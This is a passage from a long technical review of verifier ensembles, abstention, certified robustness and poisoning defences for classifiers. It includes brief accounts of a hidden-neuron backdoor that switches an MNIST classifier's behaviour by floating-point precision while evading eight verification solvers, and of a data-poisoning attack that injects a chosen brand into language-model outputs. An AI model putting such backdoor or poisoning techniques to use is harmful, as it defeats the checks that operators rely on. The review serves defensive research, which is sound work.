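| 50% | 95% | 5.9% | 610 |
| 10% | 85% | 3.1% | 410 |
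| 5% | 60% | 1.0% | 460 |

Each stricter threshold lowers both the error rate and the answer rate. The 10% threshold gives the lowest loss, as the rule predicts. At lower thresholds, the system starts flagging inputs that would have added less loss if it had answered them. Researchers call this approach selective classification.

Nobody knows r for a particular input, but a classifier's own confidence is one estimate of it. A verification ensemble provides a cruder estimate by sorting inputs into those on which the models agree and those on which they disagree. An operator can measure the error rate in each group on labelled test data and apply Chow's rule to each group as a whole.

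### When a repair helps

Among the inputs on which the target model and the ensemble disagree, let t be the share on which the target model is right and e the share on which the ensemble is right. They can't both be right, so t + e is at most 1, and on the remaining inputs both are wrong. A repair then has one of three effects:

- It fixes a wrong label, on a share e of the disagreements.
- It breaks a correct label, on a share t.
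- It replaces one wrong label with another, on the rest.

Repairing every disagreement changes accuracy by d(e − t), where d is the disagreement rate and e and t are the fractions of disagreements on which the ensemble and the target model, respectively, are right. Repair therefore raises accuracy only if e exceeds t. With 500 disagreements among 10,000 inputs, e = 0.5 and t = 0.3, repair corrects 250 labels but replaces 150 correct labels with wrong ones, so accuracy rises by one percentage point.

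A system that repairs every disagreement always outputs the ensemble's label, because the ensemble and the target model give the same label when they agree, and repair uses the ensemble's label when they disagree. Repair therefore helps exactly when the ensemble is more accurate than the target model.

A wrong label incurs a loss W and a flag incurs a loss F, assuming that whoever receives a flagged input labels it correctly. The expected loss per disagreement is then (1 − t)W for keeping the target model's label, (1 − e)W for repairing it and F for flagging the input. In the example, these are 0.7W, 0.5W and F, so repairing is always better than keeping the label, and flagging is better than repairing if F is less than half of W.

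That changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the target model predicts "tumour" on 100 medical scans, the ensemble predicts "no tumour" on all of them, and the ensemble is right on 60. Keeping the target model's labels causes 60 false alarms, while repairing them causes 40 missed tumours.

| False alarm costs | Missed tumour costs | Flag costs | Do nothing | Repair | Flag | Cheapest |
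|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 | repair |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 120 | 100 | do nothing |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 60 | 120 | 30 | flag |

The models' predictions are the same in all three rows. In the second row, repair is the most expensive choice even though the ensemble is right more often than the target model.

### Arguing machines

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) tested the simplest form of flagging. A second system, trained separately for the same task, runs beside the first, and a person decides whenever the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. The method uses only these outputs, so it can check a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

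In the image experiment, ResNet-50 was the target model and VGG-16 the verifier. The two models predicted different classes for 11,645 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 23.3%. Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would label all of these images correctly. They also counted "top-5" errors, in which the right class is not among a model's five highest-ranked classes.

| Method | Wrong label | Top-5 error |
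|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| The two models combined | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| A person labels 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| A person labels the disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Part of the improvement came from having a person label almost a quarter of the images, but choosing those images by disagreement removed more than twice as many errors as choosing them at random.

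These figures also explain why combining the models automatically achieved so little. ResNet-50 was right on 38% of the disagreements, VGG-16 on about 21%, and neither on the remaining 41%. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two labels would have left about 20% of all images mislabelled, roughly twice the error rate with a person's help.

Flagging did not catch images on which both networks gave the same wrong label. These made up 10.7% of all images, and about 14% of those the system labelled without a person. The 2017 paper claimed that disagreement was enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily", but the abstract of the conference version, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019), omits that word. The assumption that the person labels every flagged image correctly matters less, because the overall error rate would rise only to 13% if the person mislabelled one in ten.

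The driving experiment used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot as the primary system. The second system was a neural network that computed a steering angle from up to a second of forward-facing video. It learned from a sample of 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas. If the two steering angles differed by more than a threshold, the driver received an alert. Fridman and colleagues ran this setup live in a Tesla Model S and also tested it on recorded disengagements, the moments when the driver or Autopilot ended automated steering. They report that it predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators labelled as challenging.

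That is a high detection rate, but the alarm's usefulness also depends on how often it goes off during uneventful driving. The second network also learned from periods when Autopilot was steering, so it may share some of Autopilot's weaknesses.

### What an "undecided" output buys

Flagging is harder to justify when the models are already accurate. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* reports how pairs of networks with an "undecided" output performed on MNIST's handwritten digits. The experimenters paired a convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.42%, with various partners:

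| Partner | Partner's own error rate | Pair wrong | Pair undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1.60% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Similar convolutional network | 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

Both partners roughly halved the errors, but the weaker one caused more than three times as many flags. When the experimenters instead added the two convolutional networks' scores and always output a label, 0.37% of the labels were wrong. By comparison, flagging lowered the error rate by 0.16 percentage points but withheld 0.46% of the answers. By Chow's reasoning, flagging is worthwhile only if a wrong label is at least 2.9 times as harmful as a flag.

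Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar (2020), in *Meet MASKS*, used a much stricter test with many more models. MASKS works as follows:

1. It makes up to 100 noisy copies of the image by scattering black and white dots over it.
2. Each classifier labels the original and all the copies, which gives a set of possible classes.
3. The system keeps only the classes that appear in every classifier's set.
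4. If exactly one class remains, the system outputs it. If several remain, or none, it flags the image.

Suppose three classifiers are given a picture of a zero. The first outputs the labels 0, 6, 8 and 9, the second outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the third outputs 0, 2 and 9. Only 0 appears in all three sets, so the system accepts it, although none of the classifiers was consistent. The paper calls this label "verified", but that means only that the models' outputs overlap in a single class, not that the label is proven correct.

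On a four-class version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 10,000 small test pictures of clothing, 1,000 classifiers voting by majority gave 64 wrong labels and flagged nothing. With the same classifiers, MASKS gave 17 wrong labels and flagged 395 pictures. It avoided 47 errors, but the vote had labelled most of the flagged pictures correctly.

Adding classifiers can raise or lower the answer rate. On Fashion-MNIST, flags rose from 90 with one classifier to 395 with 1,000, because each new classifier could rule out the correct class. On 131 classes of fruit and vegetable photographs, a single classifier was so unstable under noise that MASKS flagged more than half of the images. With 74 classifiers, the answer rate rose from 48% to 70% and wrong labels fell from 233 to none, because the extra classifiers ruled out wrong alternatives.

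A third design decides for each model separately whether to trust it. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), Aldomà, Brando and colleagues arranged three small classifiers for German road signs in a row. A separate network for each classifier estimated the probability that the classifier's answer would be right. If the estimate was above 0.9, the classifier answered. Otherwise, the image went to the next classifier, which had been trained on the images that earlier stages had passed on. If none of the three answered, the system flagged the image.

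The first classifier alone was right on 62.5% of the test images. The full system labelled 64.1% correctly, mislabelled 7.9% and flagged 28.0%. When the last classifier had to answer every time, the system got 67.3% right, but it was right on only 412 of the 3,533 images it would otherwise have flagged. About 88% of the flags therefore replaced an error.

These results can be compared by their break-even ratio, which is the number of extra flags divided by the number of errors they avoid. Flagging is better than repair when a wrong label is more than that many times as bad as a flag.

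| System | Wrong without flagging | Wrong with flagging | Flagged | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldomà and colleagues, road signs | 32.7% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 1.1 |
| Fridman and colleagues, ImageNet | 24.4% | 10.7% | 23.3% | 1.7 |
| *Examining Redundancy*, two convolutional networks | 0.37% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 2.9 |
| MASKS, clothing | 0.64% | 0.17% | 3.95% | 8.4 |
| MASKS, digits | 0.51% | 0.03% | 4.78% | 10.0 |
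| MASKS, fruit | 1.70% | 0% | 30.1% | 17.7 |

The tasks differ too much for these results to rank the designs. They do show that flagging offers a good trade-off when the models are often wrong and a poor one when they are nearly always right. MASKS would be a poor choice for sorting holiday photographs, but a ratio of 10 may be acceptable in medicine, where missing a disease can be far worse than having a doctor take a second look. The comparison with majority voting also omits an obvious alternative, flagging any image whose winning label gets less than, say, 90% of the vote. That might avoid many of the same errors with fewer flags.

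### Turning errors into omissions

Engineers who build safety-critical systems distinguish between a component that gives a wrong output and one that gives none. The surrounding system can detect a missing output and respond to it, whereas a wrong output looks like a correct one. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should stop pursuing perfect accuracy and instead turn as many errors as possible into omissions, or withheld predictions.

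Evaluations of flagging use two measures, the share of the classifier's errors that the system withholds and the share of withheld predictions that were errors. Neither measure is enough alone. On ImageNet, the arguing machines system withheld 57.6% of the classifier's errors, and 62.4% of the predictions it withheld were errors.

Khokhar and colleagues described nine designs and tested most of them on tabular data and images, including some unfamiliar or altered inputs. The same design could do very well on one task and poorly on another. They paired a decision tree with a second model that checked each input. On metro equipment data, the tree was wrong 12.6% of the time. The checker withheld 12.6% of predictions, almost all of them errors, and practically no errors remained. On data about computer network attacks, it cut the error rate from 12.3% to 2.6%, but it withheld 22.2% of predictions,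 more than half of which were correct.

Voting left the fewest errors overall on both tabular and image data, but it also withheld many correct predictions. Two other designs were meant to keep giving predictions. One passed doubtful inputs through a series of classifiers, the last of which rarely or never withheld a prediction. The other trained an additional classifier to combine the others' outputs. On tabular data, neither design flagged any of the unfamiliar inputs.

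The combining classifier did raise the number of correct answers on tasks with two classes, which flagging can't do. It learned that when the other models withheld a prediction, the data point was probably an anomaly. With two classes, evidence against one label is evidence for the other, so switching a doubtful prediction can repair it. The method did not carry over to image tasks with seven or more classes, where ruling out "horse" still leaves several possible labels.

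### Checking the input against the label

All the verifiers described so far repeat the target model's task. A classifier estimates how probable each label is given the image, whereas *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a verifier to estimate how probable the image is given the label. If the classifier labels a photograph of a house number "horse", the verifier calculates how well that photograph fits the horses in the training data.

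The verifier is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers and a label. The decoder is given the correct label during training and the classifier's predicted label in use. If the label is wrong or the image is unlike the training data, the decoder should rebuild the image badly, which lowers the image's estimated probability.

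This works only if the decoder depends on the label. If the compressed numbers already contain enough information to show that the picture is of a bird, the decoder can rebuild a bird whatever label it receives. Training therefore penalises the encoder for passing on information about the class. Che and colleagues tested the verifier with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. It rejected 98.4% of the house numbers with the penalty and 62.6% without it.

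The threshold is set using only normal images, so that 95% of them pass. The operator needs no examples of attacks or unfamiliar inputs, and can replace the classifier without retraining the verifier. But the system flags one normal image in twenty. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the verifier catches 98 of them, it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so about five flags in six are false alarms.

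Che and colleagues report the probability that their verifier scores a normal image higher than an attacked one, which would be 50% for a useless detector. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was 99% for the basic iterative method and between 86% and 90% for two attacks that search for smaller changes. They suggest passing rejected images to a second classifier that is less accurate but harder to fool. This would combine flagging with repair, since the second classifier would supply a label for each flagged image.

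### When nobody can take over

Supporters of repair reply that some systems can't stop and wait for a person. Khokhar and colleagues agree that stopping is not an option in aerospace, so the system has to tolerate the missing answer in some other way. But a railway controller can treat a silent component as faulty and bring the train to a safe state, and a car can slow down or look up the speed limit on a map if the flag comes early enough.

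One objection to flagging is that F, the penalty for a flag in Chow's terms, can be very large. If it exceeds the penalty for a wrong label, the system should never flag. Even then, repair isn't necessarily the right choice, because the operator can keep the target model's label. Repair is better than keeping that label only if the benefit of the errors it corrects outweighs the harm of the correct labels it makes wrong.

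Repair can break more answers than it fixes. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had language models write out solutions to geometry problems and give a numerical answer. The task was not classification, since the answer could be any number. They trained a separate model to repair the solutions, using 935 examples that included both errors to correct and correct answers to leave alone. With four attempts per problem, the repair model fixed 5 answers and broke 26, and accuracy fell from 82.61% to 71.20%. With 16 attempts, accuracy fell by 16.3 percentage points.

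The percentages imply 184 problems, 152 of which had correct answers before the repair. The model therefore fixed about one in six of the wrong answers and broke about one in six of the right ones. Because there were almost five times as many right answers, it broke far more answers than it fixed. Yue and Qu found that the model had learned to solve each problem again instead of making careful edits.

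A milder kind of repair also failed. Yue and Qu trained a model to read one solution for each candidate answer and choose between them, then compared its choices with a vote weighted by a verifier's scores. When the two differed, the model corrected a wrong vote 149 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 214 times. The weighted vote itself, however, raised accuracy on a set of hard problems to 53.4%, from 42.9% under simple majority voting. Changing answers can therefore help, but each method must be tested to see whether it corrects more answers than it spoils.

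This also helps explain why XEnsemble's repairs worked so well on attacked images. The target model was wrong on almost all of them, so the repairs had very few correct labels to spoil. On ordinary inputs most of the model's labels are correct, and the same verifiers can introduce more errors than they fix. An operator who has a choice can start by flagging. The people who handle the flagged inputs will produce correct labels for them, which the operator can use to measure e and t and decide whether automatic repair would be an improvement.

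## The case for trusting only what has been proved

An error rate measured on test data is a poor guide to inputs unlike that data, and attackers choose such inputs deliberately. Adaptive attackers have often broken defences supported only by test results. Supporters of a third view accept an ensemble's vote as evidence but trust only properties that have been proved. Such a property can be modest, for example that no input change below a certain size will alter the label, but within its assumptions it holds against every attack, including those nobody has tried.

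A test covers one input, while a proof covers every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The most widely studied property is local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given one. A program called a solver searches that region for a counterexample. The property is proved if the solver establishes that none exists, and remains undecided if the solver runs out of time. The literature also calls these solvers "verifiers", although they are search programs rather than models trained for the task.

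### Proving that two models can't err together

A solver can check an ensemble by treating all its members as one large network, but the search time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, tried this with teams of five very small networks, and 35% of the searches on MNIST were unfinished after 24 hours. Searches covering two members typically took a few seconds, so they used pairs to choose the team:

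1. Train ten networks and collect 200 images that all ten label correctly.
2. Pick any five networks as the starting team.
3. For each pair and each image, have the solver search the surrounding region for an altered version that both networks get wrong. Their wrong labels may differ.
4. Give each pair a mutual error score, the share of regions in which the solver found such a version. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with its teammates.
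5. Replace a low-scoring network with an outsider that scores higher alongside the other four, and repeat until no swap helps.

For example, a network that can err together with the other four networks in its ensemble in 10%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the regions, respectively, has a uniqueness score of 90%.

The ten MNIST networks were between 96.3% and 96.6% accurate, so accuracy was almost no help in choosing between them. The first team needed 12,000 searches, one for each combination of ten pairs of networks, six region sizes and 200 images, all of zeros. At one of the smaller sizes, the team's two weakest members had uniqueness scores of 88.4% and 88.6%. Amir and colleagues replaced each in turn with a network that had scored 98.9% in another team. The solver then checked each whole ensemble around 200 random test images. Both new teams gave provably correct labels around more of these images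 than the old team, and not only around zeros, while ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Moving a low-scoring network into a good team had the opposite effect.

Ordinary attacks search for joint errors faster than the solver, but they miss many. In 108,000 searches on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the solver found 49,978 joint errors and the best of three attacks found 27,703. The attack also made the teams look safer than they were, giving the two MNIST teams average uniqueness scores of 83.1% and 92.5%, compared with the solver's 55% and 77%.

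The swaps guarantee fewer joint errors only around the 200 chosen images. A completed search that finds nothing gives a stronger result, because it proves that at least one of the two networks is right at every point in the region. If they agree anywhere in it, they must agree on the correct label, so a system that flags every disagreement can't output a wrong label there. The same reasoning extends to larger teams. If no two of three networks can err together, at most one is wrong at any point, and a majority vote is right throughout the region. (Amir and colleagues' teams averaged their scores instead, so this argument does not apply to them directly.)

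*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives another way to prove the same kind of result. If more than half of the models each provably assign the same label throughout a region, so does their majority vote. An operator can therefore check the models one at a time.

Proving that a label is correct requires knowing the correct label at the centre of the region. The operator knows it for test images but not for an input that has just arrived, so for a new input a solver can prove only that the label is stable.

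Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, extended the method from small regions to whole input domains. They used a solver to measure how far independently trained controllers, including ones for internet congestion, could disagree. The method assumes that there are many ways to be wrong but that correct outputs tend to be alike, which *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) calls the "Karenina hypothesis". The solver proves how far the controllers can disagree, but it is still a hypothesis that agreement means they are correct.

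### A radius from noisy votes

Randomized smoothing works with networks too large for a solver, because it needs only their outputs. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If the input moves a short distance, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of votes for each label can't change abruptly. This gives a radius within which the winning label must stay the same:

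R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose an ensemble of three verifiers labels 1,000 copies of a photograph, each with random noise added (σ = 0.5), and its combined label is "horse" for 940 of them. The true probability of that label might be slightly lower than 0.94, but a standard statistical bound puts it at 0.926 or more with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.926) is about 1.45, the radius is 0.5 × 1.45, or about 0.72.

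This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so an attacker could change every value by about 3 brightness levels out of 255, or a single value by about 184, without changing the smoothed ensemble's label. Even if all 1,000 copies were labelled "horse", the lower bound would be 0.997 and the radius only 1.37. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, there is no radius and the system flags the input.

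The proof applies to the label chosen by the noisy vote, not to any one network's label on the original image. At 95% confidence, an unlucky sample of noise can still produce a radius that is too large.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, smoothed ensembles of five networks. They trained each network on noisy images, in some versions with a different amount of noise for each network. One version combined the outputs with a geometric median, the probability vector with the smallest total distance to the networks' own vectors. Another gave more weight to networks with better certified accuracy, the share of images that a system labels correctly with at least a given radius. They compared these with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the certified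 accuracies were:

| Radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, median, same noise | CEAR, weighted, varied noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 30% | 31% | 36% |

At a radius of 0.5, the best version of CEAR beat the single network by 14 percentage points, compared with nine for SWEEN. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply using an ensemble. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that averaging several models enlarges the radius by reducing the random variation in the gap between the top class and the others. However, CEAR took about five times as long as the single network to process 10,000 images.

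More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. At a radius of 1, every system in the table scored zero. Doubling the noise raised the median version's score at that radius to 25% but lowered its accuracy at radius zero from 79% to 70%.

With smoothing, operators also lose one advantage of the repair systems, the ability to download ready-made verifiers. Ordinary classifiers perform badly on images with Gaussian noise, so a smoothed version tends to perform poorly unless its developers trained it on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid this training by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. They report nearly ten times less work per image,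 and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

Another way to save time is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a quick test calibrated on unlabelled examples. The test guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass it and have a label that an attack has changed. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14 and ran the network 2,000 times per image. The quick test approved 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. But the guarantee holds only if the calibration examples are representative of the unaltered inputs. Because it is an average, it also doesn't cover any particular image or class, so the failure rate for one class could be far more than 5%.

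### Votes that survive poisoned labels

An attacker may also corrupt the training data, for instance by changing some labels from "horse" to "deer". Verifiers trained on the same data could then all learn the same mistake. Partition aggregation prevents this by dividing the data into separate parts and training one model on each, so one false label can affect only one vote.

Suppose eleven such models vote 7 for "horse", 3 for "deer" and 1 for "dog", with ties going to "horse". Two false labels can move at most two votes from "horse" to "deer", which gives a 5–5 tie that "horse" wins, so the prediction is certified against any two changed labels. A third could make the vote 4–6 and change the prediction to "deer". In general, the number of changed labels certified against is half the vote gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

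This calculation assumes the worst case, in which one false label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's vote. If each model in the example required at least 20 changed labels, the attacker would have to change at least 60 to alter three votes, and the certificate would rise from 2 to 59.

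Their results contradict the usual advice to use many partitions. On CIFAR-10, with one strongly regularised type of model, half of the correct predictions withstood at least 219 changed labels with 10 partitions but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. Using no ensemble sometimes worked even better. When the task was to distinguish ones from sevens, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of changed labels that reduced the best ensemble's to zero. In such cases the ensemble had made a proof easier to obtain but had reduced the model's own resistance to changed labels.

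The certificates behind these figures are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, the error shrinks as the network gets wider but does not vanish. The method also assumes that the attacker can change the labels but not the images, since the models share features learned from all the images. It does not protect against inputs altered after training.

Researchers have since applied partitioning to other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each label and each connection in a network of linked records to exactly one partition, so that a false connection also affects only one model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has 20 language models vote on each successive token (a word or part of a word). Because its certificates are conservative, the paper also tests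 a real attack that manipulated 10% of the training data to inject a chosen subject into the output. With "Starbucks" as the subject, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against the ensemble, though the 1.6% was measured on this one attack and is not a certified limit.

### Proving that an output obeys a rule

Some requirements concern the output itself. A film service might require that its classifier never recommend an adult category to a child. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022), in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, study a module that enforces such rules. Unlike the verifiers in an ensemble, the module is fixed, not trained. If the input and the predicted label satisfy the rule, the module passes the label on. Otherwise, it substitutes a label that satisfies the rule, such as the permitted label with the highest score.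 With ten classes, this takes at most ten checks.

The guarantee is that every output obeys the rule, provided that each input has at least one permitted label. A permitted label can still be wrong, and enforcing a rule that conflicts with the correct answers can increase the error rate.

A rule that never excludes a correct label can't make a given model worse, because it blocks only wrong answers. But it can change which model is best. Suppose model A makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and the rule permits all 10 errors. Model B makes 12, but 11 break the rule, and the module replaces those with the right label. A developer who chose a model before adding the rule would pick A and end up with 10 errors, when B would have left only one.

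Nishino and colleagues prove that if a type of model can fit the task perfectly and training comes within an error of ε, adding the rule afterwards gives a result within ε of the best that any model of that type could achieve with the rule. They also prove that this guarantee can fail if no model of that type can fit the task perfectly, even when the rule is always true. Developers who know the rule in advance can include it in training without increasing the standard upper bounds on error.

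The module can also enforce a form of robustness by requiring any input very close to a stored example to get the same label as that example. This protects only inputs that close to a stored example.

### Learned checks with error bounds

Usually nobody can write down a rule that separates right predictions from wrong ones. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, train a "corrector" to accept or reject a classifier's predictions, and bound how often it will accept a wrong prediction or reject a right one. Despite its name, the corrector only flags predictions and doesn't supply new labels.

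For each predicted class, the corrector computes a score from the classifier's internal activations. Its designers set a threshold so that a chosen share of known errors, say 80%, score below it, and the corrector rejects every prediction that scores below the threshold. New errors may not follow exactly the same pattern, so the share of them guaranteed to be rejected is lower than the chosen share. How much lower depends on the number of known errors. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data are distributed, but new inputs must come from the same source as the old ones.

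Tyukin and colleagues tested this on a classifier that identifies types of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces:

| Predicted type | Known errors used | Upper bound on errors accepted | Errors accepted in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 53 | 43% | 31% |
| 3 | 64 | 39% | 58% |
| 4 | 1,562 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 45 | 46% | 73% |

Two of the five results exceeded their bounds. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to small samples, since the test contained only 12 errors for type 3 and 15 for type 5. That is plausible for type 3, but for type 5 a result this bad would occur only about 3% of the time even if the true rate were equal to the bound. Another possible cause is that the experiment used the same data to choose the scoring method and to set the threshold, because labelled images were so scarce. The theorem requires designers to choose the scoring method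 without looking at the data that set the threshold, so it may not apply to the system that was tested, even if its proof is sound.

The corrector was also very cautious. It accepted 157 of 887 test predictions, of which 108 were correct.

### A stable label can be wrong

Most of these certificates concern whether a label can change, not whether it is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports on a classifier that was correct on 71.9% of test cases from HIGGS, a two-class physics task. A method that assumed exact arithmetic certified 82.9% of the cases as robust, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct, so about a quarter of the certified labels were wrong.

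A certificate issued at run time is also limited because the system computes it around the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a horse by a distance of 2, and the ensemble classifies the result as "deer" with a certified radius of 0.7. The certificate is valid, but it offers no protection because the original photograph lies outside that radius.

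The radii are also small. Measured the same way, the changes in XEnsemble's CIFAR-10 tests were at most 0.43 for the iterative attack and about 0.87 for the one-step attack. CEAR's best certified accuracy was 51% at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 1, whereas XEnsemble's best team correctly labelled an average of 82% of attacked images, but without proof. A slight rotation or a sticker on a road sign can easily change an image by more than any of these radii.

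In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They worry that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes and that users will expect too much of anything called "guaranteed".

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already argued that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that a certificate ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the latest defence. For example, XEnsemble's 82% applies to eleven attacks by someone who didn't know about the verifiers, while CEAR's 51% is a lower bound for every attack within the radius, even by someone who knows the whole defence. Certified accuracy also partly answers the objection about wrong labels, because it counts only predictions that are stable and correct.

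### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. In double precision, the result is 1. The order of additions can also change the result, and that order varies with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed at once.

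Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They hid a neuron that performs such a sum inside an MNIST classifier and used its result as a switch. The classifier was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. In other versions, the switch depended on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known solvers in ten configurations. None detected the precision switch or the hardest order switch, although the latter never activated in the environments tested.

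These failures required someone to tamper with the network, and Murray's results suggest that rounding is a much smaller problem otherwise. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the radii people use, from 0.14 to 0.3, a search found none for any test image. Murray then added large constants inside the networks and cancelled them in the last layer, which would make almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies rounding errors. The altered CIFAR-10 classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but at least 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%, were now false. This matters to an operator who downloads verifiers from strangers, since neither accuracy tests nor ordinary certificates would reveal the change.

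Murray addresses this by including rounding error in the proof. The method uses the gap between a network's top score and each of the others, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that gap can shrink as the input moves. If the gap is 2 and the constant is 5, moving the input within a radius of 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the label is safe in exact arithmetic. Murray's certifier adds to that 1.5 the largest possible effect of rounding anywhere within the radius. The label is still safe if that effect is 0.1, but not if it is 0.6.

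The certifier rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per input. On five of six models, allowing for rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but measuring the rounding errors in advance with a more precise version of the network raised it to 33.0%. ERAN, an established tool that also accounts for rounding, did worse on this task, with its share of images both certified and correct falling from 41.3% to 3.0%, even under assumptions that favoured it.

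A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the theory behind Murray's certifier but not the Python program that issues the certificates. The theory also depends on the computer following standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to need strong assumptions about the machine running the network. An operator who relies on several verifiers would have to establish that such assumptions hold for each one, and do so again whenever the hardware or software changes.

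## Do independently trained models fail independently?

Sceptics of voting point out that separately trained models usually learn from the same photographs, even if they start from different random weights or use different network designs. If those photographs include no deer in fog, none of the models has had a chance to learn what a deer in fog looks like. If annotators labelled a batch of ponies "dog", every model has learned from the mistake. When three models agree, their votes may therefore reflect the same evidence counted three times. In that case, a majority vote of three models that each err on 10% of inputs won't reach the 2.8% error rate expected if they failed independently.

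Software engineers argued about the same problem in N-version programming decades earlier, and they settled part of it by experiment.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

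Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times per million tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs had many failures in common. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of the same 323. The Irvine program failed 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect 0.3 joint failures.

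The shared mistakes came from similar misunderstandings. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is 180 degrees, when that point lies between the other two, or zero, when it doesn't. More than one student tested for only one of these cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

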